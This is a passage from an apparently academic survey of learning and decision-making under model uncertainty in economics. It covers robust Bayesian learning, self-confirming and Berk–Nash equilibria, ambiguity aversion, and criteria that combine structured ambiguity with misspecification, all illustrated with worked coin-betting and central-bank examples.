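Sargent used this kind of learner to explain American inflation in a 1999 book. The central bank in his model believes that higher inflation always lowers unemployment, and it keeps re-estimating how strong that effect is. In fact only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and the public comes to expect whatever inflation the bank plans.

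Suppose unemployment averages 5% and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. The bank wants to minimize the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment. If the public expects no inflation, the bank's data show unemployment of 5% at zero inflation and one point less for each point of inflation, so the bank plans inflation of 2.5%. Once the public expects 2.5%, the data show unemployment 2.5 points higher at every inflation rate. The bank now predicts 7.5% unemployment at zero inflation and plans inflation of 3.75%. Its next plans are 4.4% and 4.7%, and later ones approach 5%. By then the bank believes that ending inflation would double unemployment to 10%. But unemployment would be 5% once the public came to expect stable prices.

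In Sargent's account, the bank gives more weight to recent data, so a run of chance events can convince it that the relation has disappeared. It then cuts inflation. In a Federal Reserve paper, Tetlow and a co-author found that this account still holds under most ways of relaxing one of its strong assumptions.

The story doesn't explain why the Federal Reserve waited so long to bring inflation down when economists already had strong statistical evidence during the 1970s that planned inflation doesn't reduce unemployment. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, attribute the delay to uncertainty about models. The central bank in their paper updates the probabilities of three competing models each period and uses them to set planned inflation. Such a bank may hesitate to act on the most probable model if a less probable one predicts that doing so would be disastrous.

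### Where the shortcut works

In *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, Cogley and Sargent (2008) computed the exact Bayesian rule for households that smooth their consumption without knowing the probabilities they face. They compared it with the anticipated utility shortcut and with rational expectations, which assumes that households already know the probabilities. In several examples, anticipated utility came closer to the exact rule, while rational expectations gave the wrong reward for risk.

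The shortcut suits saving problems. A household sees its income however much it saves, so it has nothing to gain by experimenting, and the shortcut ignores only the household's uncertainty about the probabilities. Ignoring that uncertainty matters more when the household has little data or strongly dislikes risk. The shortcut is more doubtful when the agent's choices determine what it sees, as the coin bettor's do.

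### Two adjustments for doubt

A robust learner doubts both the predictions of the two candidate models and the weights on them. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, adjust for each doubt separately. Their method also covers unknowns other than the choice of model, such as a coefficient or the permanent part of a household's income.

Let *W* be the payoff from the current round plus the discounted value of all later rounds, given what the agent will have learned by then. For each candidate model *z*, the agent first allows for errors in that model's predictions:

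$$V_z(a) = -\theta_1 \ln E_z\!\left[e^{-W/\theta_1}\right].$$

This is the multiplier criterion with model *z* as the nominal model. The agent then combines these values using its weights *w*_z, allowing for errors in the weights:

$$V(a) = -\theta_2 \ln \sum_z w_z\, e^{-V_z(a)/\theta_2}.$$

In the second step, the adversary moves weight towards the models under which the action does badly. The worst-case weight on model *z* is proportional to *w*_z exp(−*V*_z(*a*)/*θ*₂). An agent doubts only the weights if *θ*₁ is infinite, and only each model's predictions if *θ*₂ is infinite.

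An agent bets once on heads, with equal weights on the two coins, *θ*₁ = 5 and *θ*₂ = 1. If it trusted the models, the bet would be worth 0.80 under one and −0.20 under the other, an average of 0.30. Doubt about predictions lowers these values to 0.76 and −0.29. Doubt about the weights then cuts the weight on the 0.9 coin from 0.50 to 0.26, and the bet is worth 0.10. The same agent would value a bet on a single coin with a nominal chance of 0.65, the average of the two candidates, at 0.21. When *θ*₁ = *θ*₂, the two formulas combine into one, and the agent values the pair of coins exactly as it values the 0.65 coin.

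The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule as if one of the candidate models were true, and applies its doubts afterwards, when it chooses. This saves a great deal of work, because otherwise the agent would have to redo the updating for every alternative model the adversary might use. But doubt alone doesn't correct the weights, so trusting and robust learners who see the same tosses have the same weights and differ only in how they use them.

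The table gives the lowest weight on the 0.9 coin at which each learner bets on heads. The figures are new calculations for this coin.

| Learner | Last round | Two rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated utility | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full Bayesian | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Robust, *θ*₁ = 5 and *θ*₂ = 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The robust learner also values experiments, so it bets more readily when another round remains. But it starts betting only at a weight of at least 0.33, and below that it never sees the coin. At a weight of 0.25, the other two learners would bet and collect evidence.

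### Why bad news weighs more than good

Hansen and Sargent (2010) write in *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* that a pessimist thinks good news is temporary and bad news lasts. Doubt about the weights makes an agent think this way even when its Bayesian beliefs are unbiased.

Suppose a worker's pay changes by 1,000 a year. The change lasts one year in one model and ten in the other. The worker gives the models equal weight but doubts those weights, with *θ*₂ set at 10,000. Ignoring discounting, a raise is worth 1,000 under the first model and 10,000 under the second. After a raise, the worst case is that it lasts only one year, so the weight on the ten-year model drops from 0.50 to 0.29. After a pay cut, the worst case is that it lasts ten years, so that weight rises to 0.71. The raise is worth 4,500 to the worker and the cut costs 6,500, whereas a Bayesian who trusted the weights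 would value both at 5,500.

Hansen and Sargent apply this to American consumption from 1948 to 2009. Their household considers two models, one in which 99% of any deviation in consumption growth carries over to the next quarter and one in which about 50% does. Hansen and Sargent chose the parameters so that both models fit the 247 quarters equally well, so a household that starts with equal weights on the two also has equal weights at the end of the sample.

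The household prefers the second model, because small shocks last for decades under the persistent one. The worst-case weights therefore favour the persistent model, by an amount that depends on the news. After several quarters of high growth, the persistent model predicts that growth will stay high, which brings the values of the two models closer together. After several quarters of low growth, it predicts a long slump, and the gap widens. In bad times, a household that doubts its models therefore gives the persistent model even more weight and demands a higher reward for risk. Hansen and Sargent call such beliefs fragile because ordinary news can shift them a long way.

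Maenhout and colleagues had to vary the penalty to make pessimism rise and fall. Here the penalties are constant, and pessimism rises and falls as the household learns about the models. The household may even dislike good news, because a run of high growth is also evidence for the persistent model.

The result helps interpret earlier work by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, who assumed that households are certain of the persistent model even though the data can't confirm it. A household that strongly doubts its weights acts almost as if it were certain of that model, even though it knows the evidence is evenly balanced. The investor in Hansen and Sargent (2020), *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, likewise fears that low growth will last and that high growth will not.

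The calculation shows how the mechanism works but doesn't establish that it drives share prices. Hansen and Sargent call the economy highly stylized, and they set the 99% carry-over in advance. With the amount of noise they assumed, the best-fitting carry-over was 83%, which lies between the values in their two models.

### Worst-case beliefs that change over time

The robust learner updates its own weights by Bayes' rule, but its worst-case weights may not follow that rule. Suppose the coin bettor can again bet on either side, considers each round separately and doubts only the weights, with *θ*₂ = 1. It starts with equal weights on the 0.9 and 0.4 coins and bets on heads. Its worst-case weight on the 0.9 coin is 0.27, because a bet on heads does worse with the 0.4 coin. After two tails, Bayes' rule would lower that 0.27 to about 0.01. But the agent now prefers to bet on tails, which does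 worse with the 0.9 coin, so its new worst-case weight on that coin is 0.07.

Hansen and Sargent attribute the conflict to the agent looking ahead when it evaluates an action and back when it estimates which model is true. They accept it because the agent still makes a plan it never regrets, by working backwards from the last period and using its ordinary Bayesian weights to summarise the past. Its worst-case beliefs about what it can observe, such as the next toss, are also consistent. Only its worst-case beliefs about the hidden quantity conflict, and this matters less when payoffs don't depend directly on that quantity.

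Alternatively, the adversary can choose one worst-case model at the start and keep it. The beliefs are then consistent by construction, but if only payoffs are discounted, the agent's doubts fade. The effective penalty after *t* periods is *θ*/*βᵗ*, so with a discount factor of 0.95 it reaches 2.8 times its initial value after twenty periods. In *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems*, Hansen, Mayer and Sargent (2010) compare four versions of the problem. Worst-case beliefs about observations are consistent in all four, but beliefs about the hidden state are consistent only in the version that imposes this consistency from the start.

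Epstein and Schneider's objection to a single entropy limit, that the agent may abandon its plans, also applies to the maxmin criterion. For example, a maxmin bettor is sure that the coin is either the 0.9 coin or the 0.4 coin, and a promoter offers a bonus of 0.1 for betting on heads in the first round and tails in the second. Under either model the two bets average zero in total, so the plan is worth 0.1 in the worst case, and the bettor accepts. After the first round, the worst case for the bet on tails is an average loss of 0.8, which is larger than the bonus, so the bettor does better to quit.

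Epstein and Schneider (2003) prevent such reversals by restricting the set of models. If the set contains two models, it must also contain every model that follows one of them in some periods and the other in the rest. They call such a set rectangular. In the coin example, the set must include a model in which the chance of heads is 0.4 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. Under that model the two bets lose 1.0 on average, so the agent declines the promoter's offer at the start.

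This way, the agent sticks to its plans and can update every model in the set by Bayes' rule, but it has to guard against a coin that changes between rounds even if it is certain the coin stays the same. In Hansen and Sargent's terms, the proposal amounts to a separate entropy limit for each period, with penalties that vary over time.

Hansen and Sargent (2022) add in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that enlarging a set of models to make it rectangular can leave the agent with a degenerate decision problem once it fears that all its models are wrong. The entropy limit allows very large errors after unlikely events, and a rectangular set must also contain models that combine those errors with an earlier period in which the events are likely. The limit may then no longer exclude any models. Their approach suits an agent with a definite list of candidate models and a vague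 fear that all of them are wrong, while Epstein and Schneider's suits one that can say, period by period, which probabilities it considers possible.

### Experimenting with inflation

A full Bayesian sometimes bets just to learn about the coin, and a central bank can likewise choose a rate of inflation partly to learn from the result. *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) studies a bank with two models, fitted to American data up to the early 1960s. In the first, which the paper associates with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, planned inflation lowers unemployment. In the second, associated with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation does. The bank wants to minimize a weighted sum of squared unemployment and squared planned inflation. It would plan some inflation if it were sure of the first model and none if it were sure of the second.

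The bank's choice also affects how much it learns. Suppose the models agree about everything except planned inflation *v*, which changes unemployment by *Bv* in the first model and has no effect in the second. If the noise in unemployment has standard deviation *σ*, each period's data move the log odds towards the true model by an average of

$$\frac{(Bv)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Doubling planned inflation quadruples the evidence, and planning none provides no evidence. To isolate the effect on policy, Cogley and colleagues solved the bank's problem twice. The bank updates its probabilities in both versions but considers how its choices affect them in only one. The difference between the two policies is due to experimentation.

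Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008), in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation*, then had the bank doubt both each model's predictions and the probabilities assigned to the models. They found that these two kinds of doubt change the bank's rule in different ways.

The coin example suggests one reason. Suppose the agent can bet once on heads or tails, or not bet. Before deciding, it can pay to learn for certain which candidate is true. The table gives the most it would pay. These figures are calculated for the coin example and don't come from the paper.

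| Agent | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Doubts only the weights, *θ*₂ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Doubts only the predictions, *θ*₁ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Learning which model is true removes all doubt about the weights, so the agent who doubts only the weights still values the information highly. The agent who doubts the predictions still doubts them after learning the answer. When *w* is 0.2, the answer is probably the 0.4 coin, and this agent would still be too cautious to bet on tails, so the information loses most of its value for this agent.

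When *w* is 0.5, both kinds of doubt make information more valuable. The trusting agent would bet on heads without paying for information and expects to earn 0.30. The doubting agents value that uninformed bet much less, so they have more to gain from the answer. Whether doubt encourages or discourages experimentation thus depends on what the agent would do without the experiment and what it must give up to run it. A central bank can't pay for the answer directly and has to accept some inflation to get it, and a bank that doubts its models' predictions also doubts its estimate of what it would give up.

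## Errors that an agent's own behaviour confirms, 1987 to 2016

A robust coin bettor that puts a weight of 0.25 on the 0.9 coin stays out, so it never sees a toss and never has a reason to change its mind. Economists were studying lasting errors like this well before anyone combined learning with robust control. In 1973 Frank Hahn proposed that an economy is in equilibrium when new data no longer lead people to revise their theories, which may still be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) survey the work that followed in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. Most of it concerns Bayesian agents that trust their models, and the long-run behaviour of these agents is the benchmark for judging whether doubting a model helps.

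### Beliefs that match everything the agent sees

Suppose an agent chooses in every round between a familiar action that always yields 0.5 and an untried one that yields either 1 or 0. It considers two models. The untried action yields 1 with probability 0.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second, and the second is correct. If the agent puts weight *v* on the second model, it expects the untried action to yield 0.3 + 0.5*v*. A trusting Bayesian who looks only at the current round therefore tries it if *v* is above 0.4.

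If *v* is below 0.4, the agent keeps to the familiar action and gives up 0.3 a round. Both models correctly predict that the familiar action pays 0.5, so the agent never sees anything that conflicts with its beliefs. Its choice is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept that Pierpaolo Battigalli developed in 1987 and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993. Let *p*(·|*a*) be the true distribution of what the agent observes after action *a*, let *q*(·|*a*) be the distribution under model *q*, and let *U*(*a*, *q*) be the expected payoff under that model. An action *a*\* is a self-confirming equilibrium if there are weights *μ* on the models such that

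$$\sum_q \mu(q)\,U(a^*,q) \;\ge\; \sum_q \mu(q)\,U(a,q) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

$$q(\cdot|a^*) = p(\cdot|a^*) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ with } \mu(q) > 0.$$

The first condition makes *a*\* the best choice given the agent's beliefs. The second requires those beliefs to be right about *a*\*, though they may be wrong about other actions. In a game, *p* depends partly on the other players' behaviour, and the conditions apply to each player.

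The central bank in Sargent's account of American inflation ends up close to such an equilibrium. Its forecasts come true at the inflation rate it plans, so it never finds out that it is wrong about the effects of ending inflation.

An agent who plans ahead and values experiments is less prone to self-confirming errors, but can still fall into them. Suppose it discounts each round by a factor of 0.95. Even if one trial revealed the truth, the expected loss from the trial would outweigh the expected benefit at a weight *v* below about 0.03.

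### Beliefs that only fit best

In these examples, at least one of the agent's models fits everything it sees. The original coin bettor, who sees every toss, has no such model, because neither 0.9 nor 0.4 matches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore keep the first condition and weaken the second. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent gives weight only to models that minimise

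$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\, R\big(p(\cdot|a)\,\|\,q(\cdot|a)\big),$$

where *σ*(*a*) is the share of rounds in which it chooses *a*. The first condition then applies to every action that it chooses in some share of the rounds. Half of the name honours the statistician Robert Berk, who proved in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs settle on the best-fitting candidates.

In the coin example, the model that gives heads a 0.4 chance fits best whichever way the agent bets, so in equilibrium the agent must put all the weight on it. Always betting on tails is therefore the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. It isn't self-confirming, because the agent expects 40% heads and sees 60%. Betting on heads would earn the most, but it is neither a Berk–Nash nor a self-confirming equilibrium.

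If some candidate fits the data exactly, its relative entropy is zero and the two definitions agree. Nash equilibrium is a narrower case, in which the data also establish the consequences of the actions the agent doesn't take.

The two errors need different remedies. The coin bettor could discover its mistake by comparing its forecasts with the tosses it has already seen, but collecting more tosses would only make it surer of the 0.4 model. The agent with the familiar action would find nothing wrong with its forecasts, however carefully it checked them, so it has to try the other action to discover its mistake.

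In a model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, a worker who overrates their own ability tries to learn the return on effort. Suppose output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise, and the worker's payoff is output minus half the square of effort. True ability and the true return are both 1, so the best effort is 1, but the worker is certain that their ability is 2. At an effort of 1, output averages 2, which the worker explains by a return of 2/3. They cut their effort to 2/3, average output falls to 1.67, and they lower their estimate of the return to 0.625. Effort and the estimated return both settle at 0.618, where the average payoff is 1.43 instead of 1.50.

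At that effort, the worker's model predicts an average output of 2.618 × 0.618, or 1.618, which is exactly right. The equilibrium is therefore self-confirming even though the model is misspecified. If the worker tried other levels of effort, the output would surprise them, but they would revise their estimate of the return because they never question their ability.

### What long-run learning leads to

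Esponda and Pouzo's main result in 2016 is that if the choices of trusting Bayesians settle down, they settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An agent that ends up always choosing *a*\* gets nearly all its data from *a*\*, so its beliefs concentrate on the models that fit those data best. If no mixture of those models made *a*\* the best choice, the agent would eventually switch.

An agent's choices don't have to settle. The survey gives a version of an example that Yaw Nyarko published in 1991. A monopolist can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, for revenue of 68, or charge 10 and sell 2 units on average, for revenue of 20. It believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but it considers only lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The true intercept is 42 and the true slope is 4.

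While the monopolist charges 2, its best-fitting demand line is 40 − 3 × price. That line predicts 10 sales and revenue of 100 at the high price of 10, so the monopolist raises its price. It then sells almost nothing and revises its estimates until the low price looks better again. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, it charges the high price in one round out of 36. At that frequency, the best-fitting line makes the two prices look equally profitable. Each high-price round loses 48 in revenue, which reduces overall revenue by about 2%.

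Learners also do not converge to every equilibrium. In 2016, Esponda and Pouzo proved convergence to any chosen equilibrium only for agents whose small optimisation mistakes fade over time. According to the survey, an action in a problem with finitely many actions and outcomes is stable if and only if it is the unique best choice under every belief that best fits the data the action generates. Stable means that, for any chosen probability below one, an agent whose initial beliefs are close enough to those best-fitting beliefs will eventually choose the action forever with at least that probability.

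The bet on tails passes this test. The familiar action fails it, because the untried action is better under some of the beliefs that fit the familiar action's data. The untried action passes, because only the 0.8 model fits the data it produces, and under that model it is best to continue. A trusting learner's early beliefs and luck therefore determine which of the two actions it settles on.

The same ideas apply when choices also affect the agent's future circumstances. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016), a worker doesn't realise that layoffs are more likely when new jobs are hard to find, and so becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) shows how to compute such equilibria for agents that use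 reinforcement learning.

None of these agents ever suspects that all its models are wrong. Esponda and Pouzo say so in the survey, and they note that this assumption suits a bias that a person doesn't notice, but not people who know that their models are approximations. They name two questions that researchers are now working on. One is which wrong models survive over time, the subject of Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), *Which misspecifications persist*. The other is how people should decide if they admit that their models may be wrong. In Lanzani's later work on the coin, for example, the agent's doubt grows when its models fit badly.

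### Caution and the untried action

Suppose the agent with the untried action considers its two models equally likely. A trusting Bayesian would expect 0.55 from the untried action and try it. A maxmin agent considers only the worst case, 0.3, so it keeps to the familiar action and loses 0.3 a round for ever.

Planning ahead doesn't help the maxmin agent. If the chance of success is really 0.3, any plan that includes a trial earns less on average than a plan without one. The worst case for any plan that experiments is therefore below 0.5 a round, however much the agent could learn.

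The trusting Bayesian doesn't always learn the truth either. If its first trial fails, the weight on the 0.8 model drops from 0.50 to 0.22, and an agent that considers only the current round gives up. If the 0.8 model is true, the agent has a 31% chance of giving up at some point and never returning. Otherwise it keeps trying the action and becomes almost certain of the truth. If the 0.3 model is true, it gives up after two trials on average and loses about 0.4 in total. Trying the action therefore risks a small loss that soon ends, whereas maxmin risks losing 0.3 in every future round.

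Milder caution has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose the agent doubts only the weights on its models, with the penalty *θ*₂ from Hansen and Sargent's method for robust learners. It values the untried action at

$$-\theta_2 \ln\!\left(v\,e^{-0.8/\theta_2} + (1-v)\,e^{-0.3/\theta_2}\right).$$

The table shows how strongly an agent that looks only at the current round must believe in the 0.8 model before it will try the action. These are new calculations for this example.

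| Penalty *θ*₂ | Lowest weight on 0.8 at which the agent tries the action |
|---|---|
| Infinite (trust) | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Maxmin | 1 |

An agent with even odds stops trying the action once *θ*₂ falls below about 0.61.

### The theorem of 2015

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, prove that this pattern is general. They measure caution with a criterion that Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005:

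$$V_\phi(a) = \phi^{-1}\!\left(\sum_q \mu(q)\,\phi\big(U(a,q)\big)\right).$$

The function *φ* is increasing, and if it is linear the agent is a trusting Bayesian. If *φ* is concave, the agent dislikes not knowing which model is true, and the criterion approaches maxmin as the curvature grows. The exponential *φ*(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/*θ*₂) gives the criterion behind the table. An agent with *φ* is more averse to ambiguity than an agent with *ψ* if *φ* is an increasing concave function of *ψ*.

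The theorem states that every self-confirming equilibrium of the less averse agents is also one for the more averse agents, and that all of them are equilibria under maxmin. For a single agent, the proof takes one line. Let *a*\* be an equilibrium for the less averse agent, with beliefs *μ*. Then, for any other action *a*,

$$V_\phi(a^*) = U(a^*,p) = V_\psi(a^*) \;\ge\; V_\psi(a) \;\ge\; V_\phi(a).$$

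The two equalities hold because the agent has chosen *a*\* long enough to know its average payoff. Every model it still considers gives the same figure, so its attitude to ambiguity makes no difference. The first inequality holds because *a*\* was the best choice for the less averse agent. The second holds because more aversion can only lower the value of an action whose average payoff is in doubt. Greater aversion can therefore lower the value of the alternatives but not of the familiar action, a result that Battigalli and his co-authors call a kind of status quo bias.

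In the untried-action problem, a trusting agent can already get stuck if *v* is low, so caution adds no new equilibrium and only widens the range of beliefs that lead the agent to get stuck. In the paper's main example, caution creates equilibria that trusting agents would never reach. A player can take a sure payoff, say 1.2, or play one of two guessing games against opponents from a large population, who each choose heads or tails. A correct guess pays 2 and a wrong one 1 in the small game, compared with 4 and 0 in the large game. The opponents want the player to guess wrong, and in equilibrium those who face guessers split evenly between heads and tails, so the small game pays 1.5 on average and the large game 2.

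A trusting player always values the large game at 2 or more, because it can guess whichever side it thinks more likely, so it never stays with anything else. A cautious player who has played the small game for years knows that it pays 1.5. Suppose this player gives equal weight to opponents in the large game all choosing heads or all choosing tails. When *θ*₂ is below about 3.8, it values the large game at less than 1.5, so it stays with the small game and gives up 0.5 a round. When *θ*₂ is below about 0.3, a cautious player can even keep taking the sure 1.2.

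The theorem depends on agents observing their own payoffs. If they don't, the familiar action is as uncertain as the others, and caution no longer favours it. If the player never learns whether its guesses were right, a maxmin player values the small game at 1 and the large game at 0 however long it has played them, so its only equilibrium choice is the sure 1.2. A trusting player never takes the sure payoff, so the two sets of equilibria do not overlap. A government whose climate policy takes decades to show its effects may be closer to this case than to that of a firm that sees its profits every quarter.

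When an agent observes its payoffs, it can be trapped only if its choice also affects what it learns. If it gets the same information whatever it does, as a household does about its income, it learns the payoff of every action, and every kind of self-confirming equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium.

Two other assumptions limit the theorem's reach. The first is that agents can't commit to randomising. A player who could commit to guessing by the toss of a fair coin in the large game would get an average payoff of 2 whatever the opponents did. Battigalli and colleagues show that if agents can commit to any randomising device and observe their payoffs, caution no longer adds equilibria.

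The second is that the agent's remaining models match its data exactly, so the theorem covers ambiguity but not misspecification. Battigalli and colleagues extend it to other penalties on changing the weights, but an agent that also doubts what each model predicts may value the familiar action less too. If that action paid 1 or 0 with equal probability instead of a sure 0.5, years of data would confirm the average, but an agent that doubts predictions with a penalty of *θ*₁ = 1 would value the action at 0.38. Formenti's 2026 paper studies this further doubt in games.

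The theorem doesn't apply to the coin bettor who sees every toss, because neither the 0.9 model nor the 0.4 model matches 60% heads. Caution has the opposite effect in this case, because enough of it stops the bettor from making losing bets on tails.

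## Doubt about which model and doubt about every model, 2016 to 2026

The 2015 theorem covers agents that don't know which of their models is right but trust that one is. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion covers an agent with a single nominal model that may be wrong. Most people who rely on models have both doubts. A government planning climate policy has several climate models, can't tell which is best and knows that all of them simplify. Hansen and Marinacci distinguished the two doubts in 2016, and Hansen and Sargent's *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* proposed a criterion that handles them together. In 2025, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues worked out which conditions on an agent's preferences lead to that criterion.

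### A set of models and a penalty for leaving it

The agent starts with a set *Q* of *structured models*, which are the ones it has reasons to propose. Each climate model could be one. So could each possible value of an unknown parameter, such as how long a change in economic growth lasts. All other probability distributions are *unstructured models*. The agent doesn't propose them as descriptions of the world and uses them only to test how an action would fare if every structured model were wrong. The criterion is

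$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{ E_p[u(a,y)] + \theta \min_{q \in Q} R(p\|q) \Big\}.$$

The adversary can choose any distribution *p*, at a penalty of *θ* times its relative entropy from the nearest structured model, so the structured models themselves carry no penalty. Suppose *Q* consists of two coins, with 0.40 and 0.45 chances of heads. A coin with a 0.6 chance has a relative entropy of 0.081 from the first and 0.045 from the second, so the penalty for using it is 0.045*θ*.

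The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter. If the choice of *q* comes last, the inner problem is the familiar one with a single nominal model, which gives

$$V(a) = \min_{q \in Q} V_q(a), \qquad V_q(a) = -\theta \ln E_q\!\left[e^{-u(a,y)/\theta}\right].$$

The agent therefore applies the multiplier criterion to each structured model and takes the lowest value. It does not need to search through the unstructured models.

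Relative entropy is one possible penalty. Another is the Gini index, which is half the average squared amount by which the ratio *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) differs from 1, weighted by *q*. With this penalty the criterion becomes

$$V(a) = \min_{q \in Q} \left\{ E_q[u(a,y)] - \frac{1}{2\theta} \mathrm{Var}_q[u(a,y)] \right\}.$$

The mean minus a multiple of the variance was an approximation for relative entropy, but here it is exact as long as no payoff exceeds the mean by more than *θ*. Outside that range the formula can give absurd results. With *θ* = 1, it gives a value of 0.055 for a 10% chance of winning 1 and −3.5 for a 10% chance of winning 10, although neither gamble can lose money. The original minimisation over *p* gives 0.055 and 0.056, because the adversary can't reduce the chance of winning below zero.

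### Coins of 0.40 and 0.45

The table applies the entropy version to a bet of 1 on tails. The figures are new calculations for this example.

| Penalty *θ* | Value under the 0.40 model | Value under the 0.45 model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.20 | 0.10 | Bet on tails |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Bet on tails |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.07 | Stay out |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.15 | Stay out |

An infinite penalty gives the maxmin criterion, under which the bet is worth 0.10. The maxmin agent bets on tails, and if the true chance of heads is 0.6, it loses an average of 0.2 a round. Its caution about which coin is right doesn't help, because both coins it considers favour tails.

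The agent stays out when *θ* falls below 1/ln(0.55/0.45), or about 4.98. Only the fear that both models are wrong has changed. If that fear is unfounded, the agent forgoes an average of 0.1 a round with the 0.45 coin and 0.2 with the 0.40 coin.

An agent with only the 0.40 model would keep betting until *θ* fell to 2.47. Adding the 0.45 model makes the agent more cautious, even though that model is closer to the truth. In general, adding a model to the list can lower the minimum but never raise it, so it never makes the agent less cautious.

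As with a single nominal model, no value of *θ* leads the agent to bet on heads. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, with relative entropy and similar penalties, if all of an agent's models give one event at least as high a probability as a second, the agent is at least as willing to bet on the first as on the second for the same prizes. Fear of misspecification can lead the agent to refuse both bets, but it can't reverse its ranking of them.

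### What the agent is convinced of and what it chooses

An agent with several models may be unable to rank two actions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe such an agent by a pair of preferences, an approach Gilboa, Schmeidler and others introduced in 2010.

The *mental preference* covers only the rankings the agent is convinced of. It ranks *a* at least as high as *b* if *V*_q(*a*) ≥ *V*_q(*b*) for every structured model *q*, and leaves the two unranked if the models disagree. The *behavioural preference* governs choice, so it has to rank every pair. Two axioms connect them:

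- *Consistency:* if the mental preference ranks *a* at least as high as *b*, so does the behavioural preference.
- *Caution:* if the mental preference does not rank an uncertain action at least as high as a sure payoff, the behavioural preference ranks the sure payoff at least as high as the action.

Staying out pays 0 for sure. With *θ* = 10, the bet on tails is worth more than 0 under both coin models, so consistency requires the agent to bet. With *θ* = 2, it is worth less than 0 under both, so consistency requires staying out. With *θ* = 3, it is worth more than 0 under only one model, and the agent stays out because of caution.

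These axioms also explain why the criterion takes the lowest value. If a sure payoff *x* is no higher than the lowest *V*_q(*a*), action *a* is at least as good as *x* under every model, so consistency makes the agent rank *a* at least as high as *x*. If *x* is higher, it is better than *a* under at least one model, so caution makes the agent rank *x* at least as high as *a*. The agent is therefore indifferent between *a* and a sure payoff equal to the lowest *V*_q(*a*).

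The main theorem derives the whole criterion from such conditions. Besides consistency and caution, it requires among other things that the mental preference follow the models whenever each of them, taken alone, ranks two actions the same way, and that the agent keep a ranking when it drops a model from the set. The conditions hold for every set *Q* if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a penalty *c*(*p*, *q*) with two properties. The mental preference ranks one action above another when all the models do, each evaluated with the penalty *c*. The behavioural preference ranks actions by

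$$V_Q(a) = \min_p \Big\{ E_p[u(a,y)] + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q) \Big\}.$$

The penalty is zero only if *p* = *q*, and once *u* is fixed, the preferences determine the penalty uniquely. It is the same for every set of models, so an agent that adds or drops a model doesn't have to revise the penalties for the others. The theorem allows many penalties besides relative entropy, and narrowing them to relative entropy takes further conditions, much as in Strzalecki's result for a single model.

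### Why an agent without this fear uses maxmin

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an agent *misspecification neutral* if it ranks *a* at least as high as *b* whenever every model gives *a* at least as high an expected payoff as *b*. They prove that such an agent must use the maxmin criterion.

Let *x* be the lowest expected payoff of *a* under any structured model. Every structured model then gives *a* an expected payoff of at least *x*, so a neutral agent ranks *a* at least as high as a sure *x*, and *V*(*a*) is at least *x*. But *V*(*a*) can't be higher than *x*, because the adversary faces no penalty for using the model that yields *x*. Therefore *V*(*a*) equals *x*.

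The bettor with *θ* = 3 fails this test of neutrality, since it doesn't bet even though tails has a positive expected profit under both of its models. The result also means that an agent may use the maxmin criterion either because it has good reason to think that the true model is on its list, or because it knows that the list may be wrong and doesn't mind.

### What the theory leaves to the agent

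The theory takes the set *Q* as given. It is meant to advise someone who already has models, not to infer those models from people's choices. But the choice of *Q* can determine the decision. If the bettor puts the 0.9 coin back on its list, a bet on tails is worth at most −0.8 and the bettor stays out at every *θ*. No number of tosses changes this, because the criterion doesn't assign the models weights that evidence could update. The bettor needs a separate rule for removing models that fit badly.

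The choice of penalty is partly a matter of convenience. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe relative entropy as the most tractable version. For the coins the choice hardly matters, since using the Gini index instead moves the switching point only from 4.98 to 4.95.

A more serious limitation comes from the theorem's condition that the agent must be indifferent between two actions if every structured model is certain they have the same outcome. The adversary therefore can't use any distribution that allows an event all the structured models rule out. So a central bank whose models all rule out the kind of deflation that worried Sims gets no protection against it, however low *θ* is. The bank could drop the condition and keep the rest of the theorem, but it would need a penalty other than relative entropy.

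The criterion also gives little guidance on decisions over time. In the paper's main example, an investor who is unsure what process drives economic growth starts by choosing a plan for all future dates. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues chose this setup to avoid asking whether the investor would later want to change the plan.

Caution is the easiest condition to dispute, because it allows a low value under one model to rule out an action that does well under all the others. Without caution, the agent can combine the values *V*_q(*a*) using any nondecreasing function.

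### Averaging instead of taking the lowest

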